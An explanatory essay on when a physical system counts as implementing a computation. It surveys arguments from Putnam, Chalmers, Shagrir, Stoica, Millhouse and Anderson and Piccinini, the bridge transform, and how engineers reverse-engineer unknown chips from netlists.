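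The rock fails this requirement partly because even the transitions that took place were not reliable. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock might have moved from *s*3 into a state that isn't on the list. Putnam argued that the rock's state in one minute determines its state in the next, but he took as given the outside conditions during that next minute. Chalmers thinks this is no more interesting than saying that if we fix the next state, the next state is fixed.

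The rock also has nothing corresponding to the parts of an automaton that a particular run doesn't use. Suppose the traffic-light controller has a fourth state, "flashing", which it enters when the power comes on and leaves for red. A run that starts at red never visits it. Putnam's method assigns no state of the rock to "flashing", so there is no fact about what the rock would do from that state.

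Some philosophers reject the counterfactual requirement. Mark Bishop argues against it in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, a rejoinder to Chalmers. Stoica finds it artificial that whether a system is computing now should depend on histories that never take place. Tim Maudlin raised a related problem about consciousness. If we block a connection in an idle part of the system, some statement about what would have happened becomes false, but nothing that actually happens changes. It is hard to believe that this could switch off an experience. The requirement is easy to accept for a person with an unknown chip, though, because they already have a log of what the chip did and want a reading that lets them predict what it will do with the next input.

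### A clock and a dial

Chalmers then shows how to get around his own objection. The object needs only two parts. One is a *clock*, a part that passes through a sequence of different states whatever happens around it. The other is a *dial*, a part with many possible positions that stays where someone puts it. Marks on a rock could serve as a dial.

For the controller with four states, two dial positions are enough.

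| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dial at 1 | red | green | yellow | red |
| Dial at 2 | flashing | red | green | yellow |

During the actual run the dial is at 1, so the object never enters "flashing". But if someone had set the dial to 2 at the start, the object would have begun in "flashing" and gone on to red, as the rule requires. Any state in the table that counts as red leads reliably to one that counts as green. (Chalmers gives the clock an infinite sequence of states to avoid trouble at the end of the run.) An automaton with more unvisited states needs more dial positions. So every object with a clock and a dial runs every automaton of this kind, and Chalmers thinks most physical systems probably have both.

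He attributes the problem to the use of automata that take no input. Each state of such a machine has exactly one successor, so its states form one or a few lines that each end in a loop, and a clock can imitate any of these lines. Inputs make the lines branch, and a clock can't follow the branches because it goes through the same sequence whatever input it receives.

Putnam claimed that any system with the right input-output behavior runs *every* automaton with that behavior, though he didn't claim that a rock could run automata with inputs and outputs. His claim was a problem for functionalism, the theory that having a mind means having the right internal organization. If any system that behaves correctly has that organization, functionalism becomes behaviorism, the theory that only behavior matters.

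Chalmers tests the claim on two machines that output 0 whatever number they receive. The first does nothing else. The second works out whether the number is prime before outputting 0. The first machine doesn't seem to be testing for primes. Suppose we give it a dial and an *input memory*, a part that goes into a different state for every possible sequence of inputs, such as a list of everything received so far. To translate the machine's state, we read the list, run the prime-testing automaton on paper with those inputs, and write down the state it reaches. This encoding gives the right transitions for all inputs, including those that never arrive. So the first machine, with these additions, counts as a prime tester. Chalmers calls the result counterintuitive, but he sees no way to avoid it for automata of this kind.

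The testing for primes happens entirely in the encoding, and no part of the machine does it. This is the same trick as finding a carry in the memory chip that only looks up sums.

### States with separate parts

Chalmers replaces these automata with *combinatorial state automata* (CSAs), whose states have internal structure. A CSA's state is a list of parts, [*S*1, *S*2, ..., *Sn*], each with its own value. The rule gives each part's next value from the present values of the parts and the inputs. An object runs a CSA only if each part has its own physical region and every combination of values would lead to the right transitions.

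A two-bit counter goes through 00, 01, 10 and 11 and then starts again. The right bit flips at every step, and the left bit flips only when the right bit is 1. A clock hand that jumps a quarter-turn every second runs this counter if we treat the counter's four states as unstructured, but not if we treat the counter as a CSA with two parts. We could define the left bit as 1 when the hand is in the second half of its circle, and the right bit as 1 when the hand is in the second or fourth quarter. But both bits would then describe the position of the same hand, and the CSA requires a separate region for each bit. Chalmers shows that without this requirement, definitions like these would let any object that runs the unstructured version also run the structured one.

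The requirement also rules out the trick with the input memory. Suppose a CSA has three parts, and we give each of the three corresponding regions its own list of inputs. The first region's next state then depends only on its own past and the new input, but the rule for the first part will usually depend on the other two parts as well. If we combine the first region from one history with the second and third from another, the labels will be wrong. The only general fix is for every region to copy the contents of all three at each step. The lists then triple in length each time, so after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10^47 times as long as at the start, which is more than any real object could store. Chalmers still thinks that such a system shouldn't count as running the CSA even in principle. He suggests requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, but leaves the details open.

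This requirement excludes the rock, the wall and the lazy prime tester, provided the algorithm has enough interacting parts. It still allows the inverted adder, because every wire remains its own region and only the names of its two values change. It also allows Shagrir's gate with three voltage ranges, because moving a boundary between voltages doesn't move anything from one wire to another.

Distributed encodings pass only if the variables don't share any wires or units. In the small network that compares pairs of bits, one pair of units carries *B*1 and a separate pair carries *B*2, so the encoding passes. The comparison reading of the circuit with two middle wires fails because both variables use the first wire. A reading that spreads many variables over the same units of a neural network would fail for the same reason, no matter how well it predicted the network's behavior.

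Chalmers worries that the condition is too strict, even for an ordinary computer with *virtual memory*. Such a computer moves a stored value to wherever there is free space and tracks it with a pointer, so the value has no fixed region. He suggests that a looser kind of independence might be enough, or that the definition could have two stages. The machine would run a more complicated CSA that includes the pointers, and a purely mathematical relation would connect this CSA to the simpler one. According to Rescorla's *A Theory of Computational Implementation*, scientific practice doesn't settle whether a "memory location" is physical or virtual, but this is harmless because people can stipulate which they mean.

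The two-stage definition would allow overlapping encodings again, but it would need a limit on how much of the computation can be left to the mathematical relation. Without one, it would also allow the lazy prime tester again. A parallel theorem gives much the same result for neural networks.

### Several computations at once

Chalmers accepts that an object can run more than one computation. On his account, every system runs a trivial automaton with a single state, a computer can run many programs at once, and a brain presumably runs different automata at different levels of detail. He answers Searle that an observer can choose which of these to talk about, but that this choice doesn't make every description correct, because whether the system runs a given computation is an objective matter.

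Much of this multiplicity is harmless. A computer running a browser also runs the browser's machine instructions, and the two descriptions don't compete. In *Computation, implementation, cognition*, Shagrir argues that a stronger multiplicity remains possible under several theories of implementation, including Chalmers's, that were designed to exclude Putnam's rock. Under these theories, he argues, the laws of nature still permit a system that runs different *complex* automata at the same time.

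This is awkward for Chalmers because he also holds that running the right automaton is enough to have a mind. Shagrir argues in *Can a Brain Possess Two Minds* (2012) that one physical system could then have two entire minds. Chalmers is willing to accept this, at least for a future computer that runs two AI programs side by side, and suggests assigning a mind to a system and an automaton together. Shagrir thinks the result is a more serious problem because it undermines the assumption that the physical facts determine the mental ones.

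The surviving claim is that some systems that meet the requirements for computing run more than one computation during the same physical process. Hemmo and Shenker (2019) call this the *multiple-computations theorem* in *The physics of implementing logic*, though they leave open there whether it is strictly a theorem. In their 2022 paper, they argue that it follows from statistical mechanics, the part of physics that connects the exact states of particles with coarser quantities such as volume or energy distribution.

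A system's exact state has many such quantities at once, and each quantity groups the possible exact states differently. A measuring device responds to only some of these quantities, but the others are just as physically real. A system runs a computation when its physical behavior fits one of these groupings in the right way, and other groupings can give other computations. This explains why there are so many groupings, but it doesn't show that many of them would pass a test as strict as Chalmers's. To show that, Hemmo and Shenker rely on particular examples, such as Shagrir's three-range gate.

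If the mind is a computation that the brain runs, the theorem leads to what they call the *many-minds problem*. One brain process would run several computations, and each could be a whole mind, even though we seem to have only one each. They distinguish this from the ordinary case in which different parts of the brain do different things.

Hemmo and Shenker argue that interaction with the surroundings isn't enough to select a laptop's computation, even though its screen and user respond to only some of its physical quantities. The user has many physical quantities too, and an electromagnetic interaction might link one of them to one in the laptop while gravity links another pair. To prefer the first pair we would need a third system, which raises the same question again. They stop the regress by identifying each kind of mental state with one particular physical quantity of the brain. The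 observer's experience then picks out one computation in the laptop, but the mind itself is no longer a computation in any important sense. Their solution also makes the laptop's computation depend on who is looking at it, so it doesn't determine which one a device runs when nobody is there.

Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Computation in Context*, argues that even Putnam's full conclusion, that everything computes everything, need not make claims about computation trivial. They can still be informative if each is made relative to a way of regarding the system that the context supplies.

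### One result read as every other result

Stoica's argument starts from the freedom to interpret strings of bits. It concerns programs that keep their input in memory and run on a computer whose clock never repeats a value. An input of *n* bits then allows 2^*n* possible runs, and no two of them are ever in the same state at the same time. We can therefore swap the labels of two runs, reading every state of the first as the corresponding state of the second and vice versa. All the transitions are still correct, and the final result for one input becomes the final result for the other. For any two inputs there are at least (2^*n* − 2)! ways to do this. The relabeling covers every possible run, so it satisfies the counterfactual requirement.

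Stoica wrote a program to demonstrate this. Two friends want to divide three 5-cent coins, two 10-cent coins and a 25-cent coin equally. The program gives each coin's value a plus or a minus sign, depending on who gets the coin, and adds up the signed values. A total of zero means the division is fair. Stoica runs only the case in which one friend gets everything, which gives 60, and decodes the answers to the other 63 cases from that result.

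For the division that gives one friend the 25-cent coin and one 5-cent coin, the decoding rule subtracts twice the value of those coins from 60. Twice 30 is 60, so the answer is zero, and the division is fair. Stoica concludes that the computer was checking all 64 divisions at once, 63 of them in encrypted form.

But adding up one friend's coins and comparing the total with half of 60 is already a complete test of the division, so the decoding rule itself performs the computation it is supposed to reveal. Stoica considers the objection that decoding amounts to undoing the computation and redoing it with another input. He replies that his program applies the rule directly, without those two steps, but the rule still has to calculate just as much. He also grants that reading off all the answers takes time proportional to 2^*n*, so the hidden computations save no work.

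A thought experiment is meant to show that a single run of a program can really perform many different computations. Many clients send encrypted divisions to a server, each with a different key. By luck, all the encrypted requests are identical, so the server runs the program once and sends everyone the same reply. Each client decrypts it and gets the correct answer to a different question. The example shows that the server's own states don't settle which question it was answering. However, each client's decryption key had to include a correction for that client's division, which the client's program calculated.

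The theorem's implications for algorithms are also limited, because the relabeling in Stoica's proof leaves the algorithm unchanged and only permutes its inputs. So even if we accept every one of these readings, the machine is adding up signed coins under all of them, though the numbers it is working on differ.

Chalmers's condition would exclude the coin example, since the decoded total depends on the memory cells that hold the signs as well as on those that hold the original total. Stoica rejects the condition because a universal computer can simulate machines with quite different internal structures, which he argues would be impossible if its physical parts had to match the parts of whatever it simulates. This is a good argument against requiring a fixed region for every variable, a requirement Chalmers already had reason to relax because of virtual memory. But it doesn't justify allowing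 every encoding, because when a computer simulates another machine, a programmer can say in advance where it will store each symbol, without first working out the results.

Stoica then argues that minds are not computations. If they were, relabeling would give every brain an enormous number of minds, nearly all with deeply incoherent beliefs. You can check that your own beliefs are fairly coherent, which would be extremely unlikely if you were one of those minds picked at random. Stoica considers the objection that an incoherent mind couldn't follow this argument, and replies that many such minds would remember following it but be confused about everything else. The argument assumes that you are equally likely to be any of these minds. But anyone who thinks the decoding key performs the computation in the coin example has no reason to count the minds produced by relabeling.

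## What could make one reading the correct one?

Chalmers's conditions exclude rocks and walls, but an ordinary circuit can satisfy them under several readings at once. If only one of those readings is correct, some further fact has to make it so, and philosophers disagree about what kind of fact that is.

Three cases can test a proposed criterion for the correct reading. The inverted adder differs from the ordinary one only in which voltage counts as 1. The three-range gate computes AND or OR, depending on whether we group its middle voltages with the low ones or the high ones. A generic recoding of eight wires, picked at random from the 256! possible recodings, scrambles their 256 joint states without any pattern. Almost everyone would want a criterion to reject the scrambled reading, but it's less obvious what it should do with the other two.

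### The voltages alone

The philosopher Mark Sprevak considered a gate that outputs 5 V when both inputs are at 5 V and 0 V otherwise. It is an AND gate if 5 V represents true and an OR gate if 5 V represents false, and nothing about the voltages determines which. Sprevak concluded that a computation depends partly on what the voltages represent. In *Individuation Without Representation*, Dewhurst (2016) agrees that the voltages don't determine whether the gate is AND or OR, but rejects Sprevak's conclusion. Dewhurst argues that the computation is the pattern of voltage changes, and that the names AND and OR are not part of it.

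Dewhurst compares Sprevak's gate with its mirror image, which outputs 0 V when both inputs are at 0 V and 5 V otherwise. An engineer could use either one as an AND gate. But if we give each gate one input of 0 V and one of 5 V, Sprevak's gate outputs 0 V and the mirror image outputs 5 V, so we can tell them apart without deciding what any voltage means.

On this view, the full nine-row voltage table gives the three-range gate's computation, and AND and OR each discard some of its detail. Adding and inv-adding are the same computation because the voltages are the same. Scrambling the labels doesn't change the computation either.

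The view gets a unique answer by making "computation" mean much less than it usually does. Dewhurst compares the three-range device that adds with a two-range device that also adds, and says that they run the same algorithm but perform different computations. So even if the voltages determine which computation a device performs, that still leaves open which algorithm it runs.

Another problem is that no two physical devices are exactly alike, so perhaps no two devices ever perform the same computation. Dewhurst calls this a serious issue and says we could either accept the result or let experts decide which properties matter, as cardiovascular specialists already do when they treat two people's arteries as the same kind of component. Shagrir replies that experts can choose only if each device has several computational properties. If a device has simpler structures, such as AND, as well as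 its basic one, then we can classify it by one of those, which is what Shagrir wanted to show.

Fresco and colleagues add that on Dewhurst's view, an AND gate working between 0 and 10 V and another working between 50 and 100 V compute different functions, while an AND gate and an OR gate can compute the same function, since their voltages can be identical.

Fresco and Miłkowski, in *Mechanistic Computational Individuation without Biting the Bullet*, try to keep the physical approach without this drawback. They count two devices as equivalent if they have the same number of digits (distinguishable kinds of state), the same number of processing units and the same input-output relations between the digits. A gate whose low range starts at 0.11 V then matches one whose low range starts at 0.1 V, and a gate that runs on water pressure can match an electrical one. They mention that the IBM 709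 and 7090 computers had the same circuit logic diagrams, although the 709 used vacuum tubes and the 7090 used transistors.

But suppose a water gate gives high pressure only when both inputs are at high pressure. It matches Sprevak's gate if we pair high pressure with 5 V, and the mirror image of that gate if we pair high pressure with 0 V. Fresco and Miłkowski rely on the larger system around a gate to fix such pairings, and they grant that people could still use each gate for either AND or OR.

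### The role in the surroundings

Gualtiero Piccinini, who developed much of the functional view, argues in *Computation without Representation* that functional properties distinguish one computation from another. *Function* here means the job a part does in a larger mechanism, rather than a pairing of inputs with outputs. People may also assign meanings to the system's states, but in his view those meanings don't help determine which computation the system performs.

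*Miscomputing Individualistically* describes how this view groups voltages. If a system's outputs don't respond differently to two voltages, the two belong to the same digit. This is a sensible rule, and it explains why engineers ignore the difference between 0.3 V and 0.4 V in an ordinary chip. It also rejects the generic recoding of the adder. The gates in an adder respond to a few individual wires, and no gate responds to a scrambled bit that depends on all eight. (The rule is less help with a neural network, where a unit typically responds to a weighted sum of many other units.)

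The three-range gate responds differently to low and middle voltages, so it has three digits under the rule. The philosopher Dimitri Coelho Mollo accepts this. He identifies a computation with a *functional profile*, which for this gate is the nine-row table with the voltages replaced by neutral labels A, B and C. Unlike Dewhurst's voltage table, the profile could also describe a device made of pipes.

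Shagrir objects that we don't classify devices this way. Suppose a factory makes sensors that all work by computing AND, and someone discovers that a few of them also distinguish a third voltage range. Shagrir thinks we would still say that all the sensors perform the same computation, because the same explanation of how they sense applies to all of them. Coelho Mollo, who classifies devices by everything they could do, thinks the three-range sensors are different because they can carry out more logical functions. Shagrir classifies devices by how they do a particular job, which is more useful to someone who wants to know how an unfamiliar device does its job.

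Piccinini also considers the gate's job, and agrees with Shagrir that a gate's context can select one of several computations. In a computer the context might be the keyboard and display, and in an animal the sense organs and muscles. Suppose the three-range gate controls an arm, which moves when the output is high and stays still when it is low or middle. This seems to favor reading the gate as AND. Shagrir answers that a closer look at the arm might show a medium-sized movement that we had counted as no movement.

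| Gate's output | Arm | Only large movements count | Any movement counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| low | still | 0 | 0 |
| middle | medium movement | 0 | 1 |
| high | large movement | 1 | 1 |
| Function of the gate | | AND | OR |

We now have to decide how to group the movements, just as we did with the voltages. We could group them by whether they reach apples, which might seem to single out the large movements, but medium movements might reach small apples.

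In *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, Fresco, Artiga and Wolf defend a version of the functional view that appeals to more distant functions when the nearby ones don't determine which computation the system performs. Shagrir argues that defenders of this approach have to show that each wider context removes the ambiguity instead of repeating it, though he doesn't claim that the approach can never work.

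The inverted adder is harder for the functional view, because both readings give every wire the same role. For example, when the result wire worth 8 is high, the display shows 8 more than when it is low. A 1 on this wire therefore adds 8 to the display on the ordinary reading, where high means 1, and subtracts 8 on the inverted reading, where low means 1. Both readings describe the same role, so no further detail about the keys and the display will favor either one.

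### What the states represent

Shagrir thinks that a computation depends on the *contents* of a system's states, meaning what they represent. His argument starts from the claim that one device can implement several automata at once. Which of them we use to classify the device can depend on its task. For example, a sensor moved from a visual system to an auditory one might do its new job using a different automaton. The sensor's internal physics is the same in both settings, so something else must determine which automaton we use to classify it. Shagrir proposes that the contents of its states do this.

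Dewhurst reports elsewhere that, for a state to have content, Sprevak requires only a basic relation of reference between the state and what it stands for, with no thinking agent involved. If the low and middle voltages of the three-range gate both stand for zero and the high ones for one, the gate computes AND. If the low voltages stand for apples and all the others for oranges, it computes OR.

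Shagrir combines the apples and oranges example with the arm example to separate this view from the functional one. The middle and high outputs both represent oranges, but the arm moves only when the output is high, so the contents favor OR while the movements favor AND. Shagrir argues that OR is the better answer because we need it to explain how the device sorts fruit, and scientists regard explanations of such tasks as computational. One of his real examples is a visual system that detects edges. But he grants that AND might explain the movements. The example then gives us a different computation for each thing we want to explain, and it is hard to see why the sorting should have priority.

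Proponents of the semantic view disagree about the inverted adder. According to Shagrir's book, a change of content changes the computation only if it changes how the physical states are grouped. If a device's outputs meant red and green and now mean oranges and apples, but the voltages are grouped as before, the computation is the same. By this rule, adding and inv-adding are one computation, because both readings use the same two groups of voltages. Sprevak counts them as two, because he thinks it matters whether 5 V stands for 1 or 0. Shagrir's earlier example of a gate between two touch sensors and an arm seems to fit Sprevak's rule better, because the two arrangements differ only in which voltage means that something touched a sensor.

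When two automata agree about the inputs and outputs, Shagrir looks at what the internal states represent. If one automaton treats a physical state as a single state and the other divides it in two, we should prefer the second if the two halves represent different things. The semantic view therefore gives us a way to choose between readings of a device's internal states, which is difficult on the functional view. It also doesn't rule out a generic recoding in principle. If an engineer really stored every number in scrambled form, using a random table, the scrambled reading would be the right one.

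This depends on an account of what makes a state represent something, which Fresco and colleagues call a vexed problem. Piccinini also objects that the approach is circular, because some theories explain what a mental state represents partly by the computations it takes part in, and they can't do so if those computations depend on what the states represent. Shagrir replies that such a theory can avoid the circle by explaining what states represent in some other way, for instance by their causes or biological purposes.

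The circularity is harder to avoid in practice. People who open an unknown chip usually find out what an internal wire represents by working out how the rest of the chip uses it, and by then they already have a reading. So what the wires represent might make one reading correct without helping people much to find it.

### The shortest translation

Millhouse (2019), in *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*, proposes a formal way to rank readings. A reading consists of two maps. One translates the system's physical states into states of an abstract machine. The other translates the abstract machine's inputs into interventions on the system, so for a calculator the input 3 might become "press the key marked 3". The maps must preserve counterfactuals, so they must also work for inputs that never arrive. Among the readings that meet this requirement, Millhouse prefers the simplest.

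Millhouse measures simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, which for a string of 0s and 1s is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it on some fixed general-purpose computer. Arbital's *Algorithmic complexity* gives the example of a string of a million 1s, which is about as complex as the number 1,000,000 because a program to produce it needs little more than that number and an instruction to repeat. But a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself. The complexity of a map is likewise the length of the shortest program that computes it.

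Specifying one item from a list of *N* takes about log₂ *N* bits if no item is special. We can use this to estimate how many bits it takes to specify a recoding of eight wires.

| Recoding | Number of possibilities | Cost of specifying one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any rearrangement of the joint states | 256! | about 1,684 bits |
| One bit per wire | 8! × 2⁸ = 10,321,920 | about 23 bits |
| Swap the labels on every wire | 1 | almost nothing |

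Some of the 256! rearrangements have descriptions much shorter than 1,684 bits, but they are very rare. There are fewer than 2^1584 programs of under 1,584 bits, so at most about one rearrangement in 2^100 can have a description even 100 bits shorter than the typical one.

A recoding spread over many wires can still follow a short rule, such as the one computers use to negate a number, "flip every bit and add 1". This favors the criterion over Chalmers's requirement that each variable have a separate region, which has trouble with such encodings.

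Simplicity therefore excludes nearly all recodings, but it can't exclude the inverted adder. The instruction to swap all the labels adds only a few bits, and which reading needs that instruction depends on the choice of fixed computer, which has nothing to do with the adder. On a computer that reads low voltages as 1 by default, the inverted reading has the shorter program. Millhouse's later paper *Virtual Machines and Real Implementations* (2018) notes that changing the fixed computer can lengthen the shortest programs by at most a constant. But that constant can easily be larger than a few bits.

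We could also build a computer with one particular scrambled table in its hardware, which would give that recoding a short description. No computer can give short descriptions to more than a tiny fraction of the 256! tables, so most of them need long ones whichever computer we choose. The three-range gate is more like the inverted adder. Its two readings differ only in whether the boundary is at 2.5 V or 5 V, and neither number is much simpler.

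Kolmogorov complexity also doesn't count running time. A program that tests whether a number is prime can be very short, even if it takes a very long time to finish. So the lazy prime tester, which only keeps a list of its inputs, might seem to have a simple reading after all.

Millhouse judges the complexity of a reading relative to the complexity of the abstract machine, which matters here. The translation for this machine has to contain the whole algorithm for testing primes, so it can't be much shorter than the algorithm. If a device does the testing itself, the translation doesn't have to, and it may be far shorter than the algorithm.

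The result depends on the exact form of the comparison, though. A generic recoding of the adder complicates the algorithm as well as the translation, because the recoded steps include the scrambled table. If we subtract the algorithm's complexity from the translation's, the two sets of 1,684 bits roughly cancel, and the scrambled reading looks no worse than the ordinary one. If we divide instead, the ordinary reading still comes out better. Millhouse admits in the later paper to having been "somewhat vague" about how to measure the machine's complexity.

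### Ordinary software

If only simple translations between physical states and program variables counted, an ordinary laptop might not count as running its own software. The computer scientist David Joslin pointed out in 2006 that one machine often implements another by running a program, and that common features such as virtual memory complicate the correspondence between physical states and the program's variables.

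Millhouse replies that Joslin exaggerates the complexity, and that these cases may even favor simplicity over its rivals. Virtual memory, for example, can have a messy arrangement but a short translation, because the computer's record of where it has put each item is part of its physical state. The translation can be "look up the location and read what is there", however scattered the items are. Without that record, the translation would have to list every location separately, but the computer couldn't find its data either.

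Joslin also imagines a harmless computer worm that calculates a thousand digits of pi. It runs for a few steps on one computer, then moves to another, taking the digits found so far. Millhouse thinks the criterion gives the right answer on each computer, where nothing unusual is happening. The case is unusual because it raises the question of what makes the runs on different computers part of one computation, which Millhouse believes nobody in the literature on implementation had studied.

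Millhouse treats implementation as a matter of degree and doesn't endorse any threshold below which a reading is ruled out. This suits a criterion that ranks readings, but it allows two readings to tie, and adding and inv-adding very nearly tie.

### Equal information

In *Introductory Remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation*, Neal Anderson and Piccinini call it notoriously difficult to say what it is for a physical system to implement a computation. The book they are introducing, published in 2024, gives their answer, which they call the *robust mapping account*. Kersten (2026), in *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation*, reviews the book and sets out its four criteria:

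- At least some physical states must map onto the states, inputs or outputs of the computation, and the system's physical dynamics must generate the computation's dynamics.
- Every step of the computation must correspond to one or more lawful physical changes.
- The physical states must carry the same amount of information as the computational states they map to. Anderson and Piccinini call this *physical-computational equivalence*.
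- An agent must be able to use the system for a computational purpose.

A description that meets only the first two criteria is *weak*, one that meets the first three is *robust*, and one that meets all four is *strong*. Ordinary digital computers have strong descriptions.

Anderson and Piccinini rely most on the third criterion, which they use against an argument, modeled on Chalmers's, that a simple physical system runs any automaton we like. The traffic-light controller made from a clock and a dial shows how such a construction can fail. When the dial and the clock are both at 2, the controller is at red, and we can tell from these positions that it was flashing one step earlier. We can't tell this from the label "red" alone, because the controller could also have reached red from yellow. The physical state carries more information about the controller's history than the computational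 state does, so the two aren't equivalent.

Applied strictly, the same test seems to reject both binary readings of the three-range gate and leave only the three-valued function. A low output shows that both inputs were low, but on the AND reading we would record it as 0, which is compatible with three different pairs of inputs. On the OR reading, we would record a high output as 1 and lose the information that both inputs were high. Accepting only the three-valued function is close to Coelho Mollo's answer, and Shagrir's factory of sensors is a problem for both in the same way.

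The criterion doesn't rule out the other two cases, inversion and generic recoding, because both are one-to-one, so the eight wires carry eight bits of information before and after. Requiring that an agent can use the system doesn't help much either. The person pressing the keys gets the same sums on every reading, and a person probing the wires could use even the scrambled reading with a 256-entry table.

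### Programs whose results make a difference

Applying any of these criteria means starting with a device and looking for a translation. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel instead started with a description of the whole universe and looked for a rule, which they call the *bridge transform*, for determining which programs the universe runs. They wanted the rule for a mathematical theory of agents that reason about a universe they are part of.

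The idea is to ask whether the physical world could have been just as it is if a program had given a different result. Suppose the program multiplies 7 by 9, and we don't know whether the answer is 63 or 42. According to our theory of the world, a calculator used for this multiplication will display the answer, whichever it is.

| Physical history | Change the answer from 63 to 42 | Does our theory allow the changed case? | Does the history require the program to run? |
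| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calculator displays 63 | answer 42, display 63 | no | yes |
| Calculator is switched off | answer 42, calculator off | yes | no |

The rule works only if our theory is uncertain about the answer. If the theory already included the fact that 7 × 9 is 63, it would never allow the changed case, and the universe would count as running the multiplication even with every calculator switched off. A fifty-fifty belief between 63 and 42 doesn't solve the problem, because changing every 63 to 42 turns it into certainty that the answer is 42, which is a different belief. Kosoy says that with ordinary probabilities, more or less every program counts as running all the time. So the theory uses a *set* of probability distributions, without assigning a probability to each one. This is called Knightian uncertainty, and it leaves an answer open without giving it particular odds.

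The rule gives us no reason to say that the lazy prime tester tests 13, because its list of inputs would be the same whether or not 13 were prime. A machine that really does the test passes through states that depend on the result. The rule's counterfactual varies the mathematics, whereas Chalmers's varied the inputs, so a translation that does all the computation itself doesn't support the claim that the machine is testing primes.

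But the rule still counts arranging 63 tiles in a 7 by 9 grid as running the multiplication, because the number of tiles depends on the answer. It also uses the results of programs rather than the steps that produce them. If we know how adding and inv-adding are related, any physical fact that depends on the result of one depends on the result of the other, so the adder counts as running both. It also counts as running a scrambled version if we know the table. The bridge transform gives a list of computations but doesn't select one of them.

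The original version had another problem, called *monotonicity*. When the calculator is off, the physical history doesn't require the multiplication to be running, but the transform still allows the possibility that it is. Agents in this theory judge each plan by the worst case their beliefs allow, so if an agent wanted to prevent some computation, the worst case would always include that computation, whatever the agent did. Kosoy and Appel therefore had to restrict the theory to agents for whom an extra computation is never bad.

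For such an agent, the destruction of the universe is the worst possible outcome, and adding a separate world never makes things worse, however miserable its inhabitants. Most people can imagine fates worse than death, so this describes human preferences poorly. Kosoy regarded this as the strongest objection to the theory and said that every solution known at the time required accepting something philosophically strange.

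In 2025 Ogren proposed a *conservative* bridge transform that removes the restriction. It starts from those possibilities allowed by the original rule in which the physical world determines as few results as possible. The multiplication still counts as running when the calculator displays 63, but the new rule drops the possibility that it is running when the calculator is off. An agent can therefore prefer that some computations never happen.

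## How do engineers work out what an unknown chip computes?

Engineers regularly work out what unfamiliar chips do without first agreeing on what makes a reading correct. Companies open competitors' chips to look for infringed patents, and security analysts search chips for hidden malicious circuits. *A Survey of Algorithmic Methods in IC Reverse Engineering* (Azriel, Speith and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into two phases. The first recovers the *netlist*, the list of a chip's gates and the connections between them, and industry has established methods for it. The second turns the netlist into a description that a person can understand, and much of that is still unsolved.

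### From silicon to gates

To get a netlist from an ordinary chip, a laboratory dissolves the package, strips off the chip's layers one at a time and photographs each layer, often with an electron microscope. Software then stitches the photographs together, recognizes the standard gates and traces the metal lines between them. Getting a netlist is easier for a *field-programmable gate array* (FPGA), a chip of general-purpose logic that a configuration file turns into a particular circuit. Anyone who has the file and knows its format can convert it into a netlist without a microscope.

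The netlist contains much less information than the designers' source code. Designers write in a language with named modules and multi-bit numbers, and synthesis software translates this into gates. In *Stealing Maggie's Secrets*, Klix, Albartus and colleagues (2024) explain that the translation removes module boundaries and any record of which wires belong to the same number and which of them carries its lowest bit. The software also merges logic from different modules and duplicates parts of the circuit.

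*SoK* (2026), a review of two decades of research, divides the remaining work into four steps: splitting the netlist into parts, identifying what each part does, recovering the algorithm and then making sense of it. In practice, according to *CRESS* (2026), engineers explore the netlist in no fixed order, and their approach depends on the chip.

### From gates to words

A *word* is a group of bits that a chip handles together, such as the bits of an eight-bit number. Subramanyan, Tsiskaridze and colleagues built a tool that finds words by first looking for the one-bit pieces of familiar components (*Reverse Engineering Digital Circuits Using Functional Analysis*).

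For each gate, the tool lists the sets of up to six upstream wires whose values determine the gate's output. A typical gate has between 15 and 35 such sets, and each set gives a small truth table. The tool compares these tables with a library. One entry is the carry function of an adder, which is 1 when at least two of its three inputs are 1. The tool compares functions, so it doesn't matter which gates the synthesis software used to build the carry.

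Next, the tool checks how the matching pieces connect. If the output of one carry function is an input to the next, the pieces probably form an adder. A *multiplexer* passes on one of two inputs, depending on a third wire called the select. Several one-bit multiplexers that share a select wire probably choose between two whole words.

The tool takes its first words from the wires going into and out of these larger components, then traces them through the design. If eight identical gates each receive one bit of a known word, their eight outputs probably form another word, as do the eight wires on their other inputs. In a 32-bit floating-point processor, the largest design in the test, the tool started with 758 words and found 2,461 by tracing. It then cut out the logic between connected words and treated each piece as a candidate module.

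Components with memory need a different test. In a counter that counts up, each bit flips when all the lower bits are 1. The tool looks for groups of *latches* (one-bit memory elements) whose connections fit this pattern. It then checks that the latches behave this way using a *SAT solver*, a program that either finds values of 0 and 1 that satisfy a set of conditions or proves that there are none.

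In a counter that counts down, each bit flips when all the lower bits are 0, rather than 1 as in an up counter. Swapping the labels 0 and 1 on every wire therefore turns an up counter into a down counter. The tool can report one or the other only because the gates in the netlist have names such as AND and OR, which are based on the convention that high voltage means 1.

### Matching blocks with anonymous wires

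A library component has labeled inputs, while a candidate module has unlabeled wires, some of which may carry inverted bits. The comparison therefore has to work whatever order the wires are in and whichever of them are inverted. For example, a block might have three inputs, *p*, *q* and *r*.

| *p* | *q* | *r* | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
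| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The output equals *q* when *p* is 0 and the opposite of *r* when *p* is 1, so the block is a multiplexer with *p* as its select wire and *r* inverted. Without this analysis, a program can find the match by trying all 3! orders of the inputs, all 2³ ways to invert them and both ways to read the output, which makes 96 combinations. More than one combination succeeds, because inverting *p* and swapping the roles of *q* and *r* still gives a multiplexer.

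Trying every combination of input order and inversion soon becomes impossible. An adder for two eight-bit numbers has sixteen inputs, which allow about 1.4 × 10^18 combinations. Matching programs narrow the search by using properties that don't depend on the order. In an adder, for example, the lowest bit of each number can affect every output, while the highest bit usually affects only one. Klix and colleagues explain that counting the outputs each input affects is enough to suggest the order of the bits.

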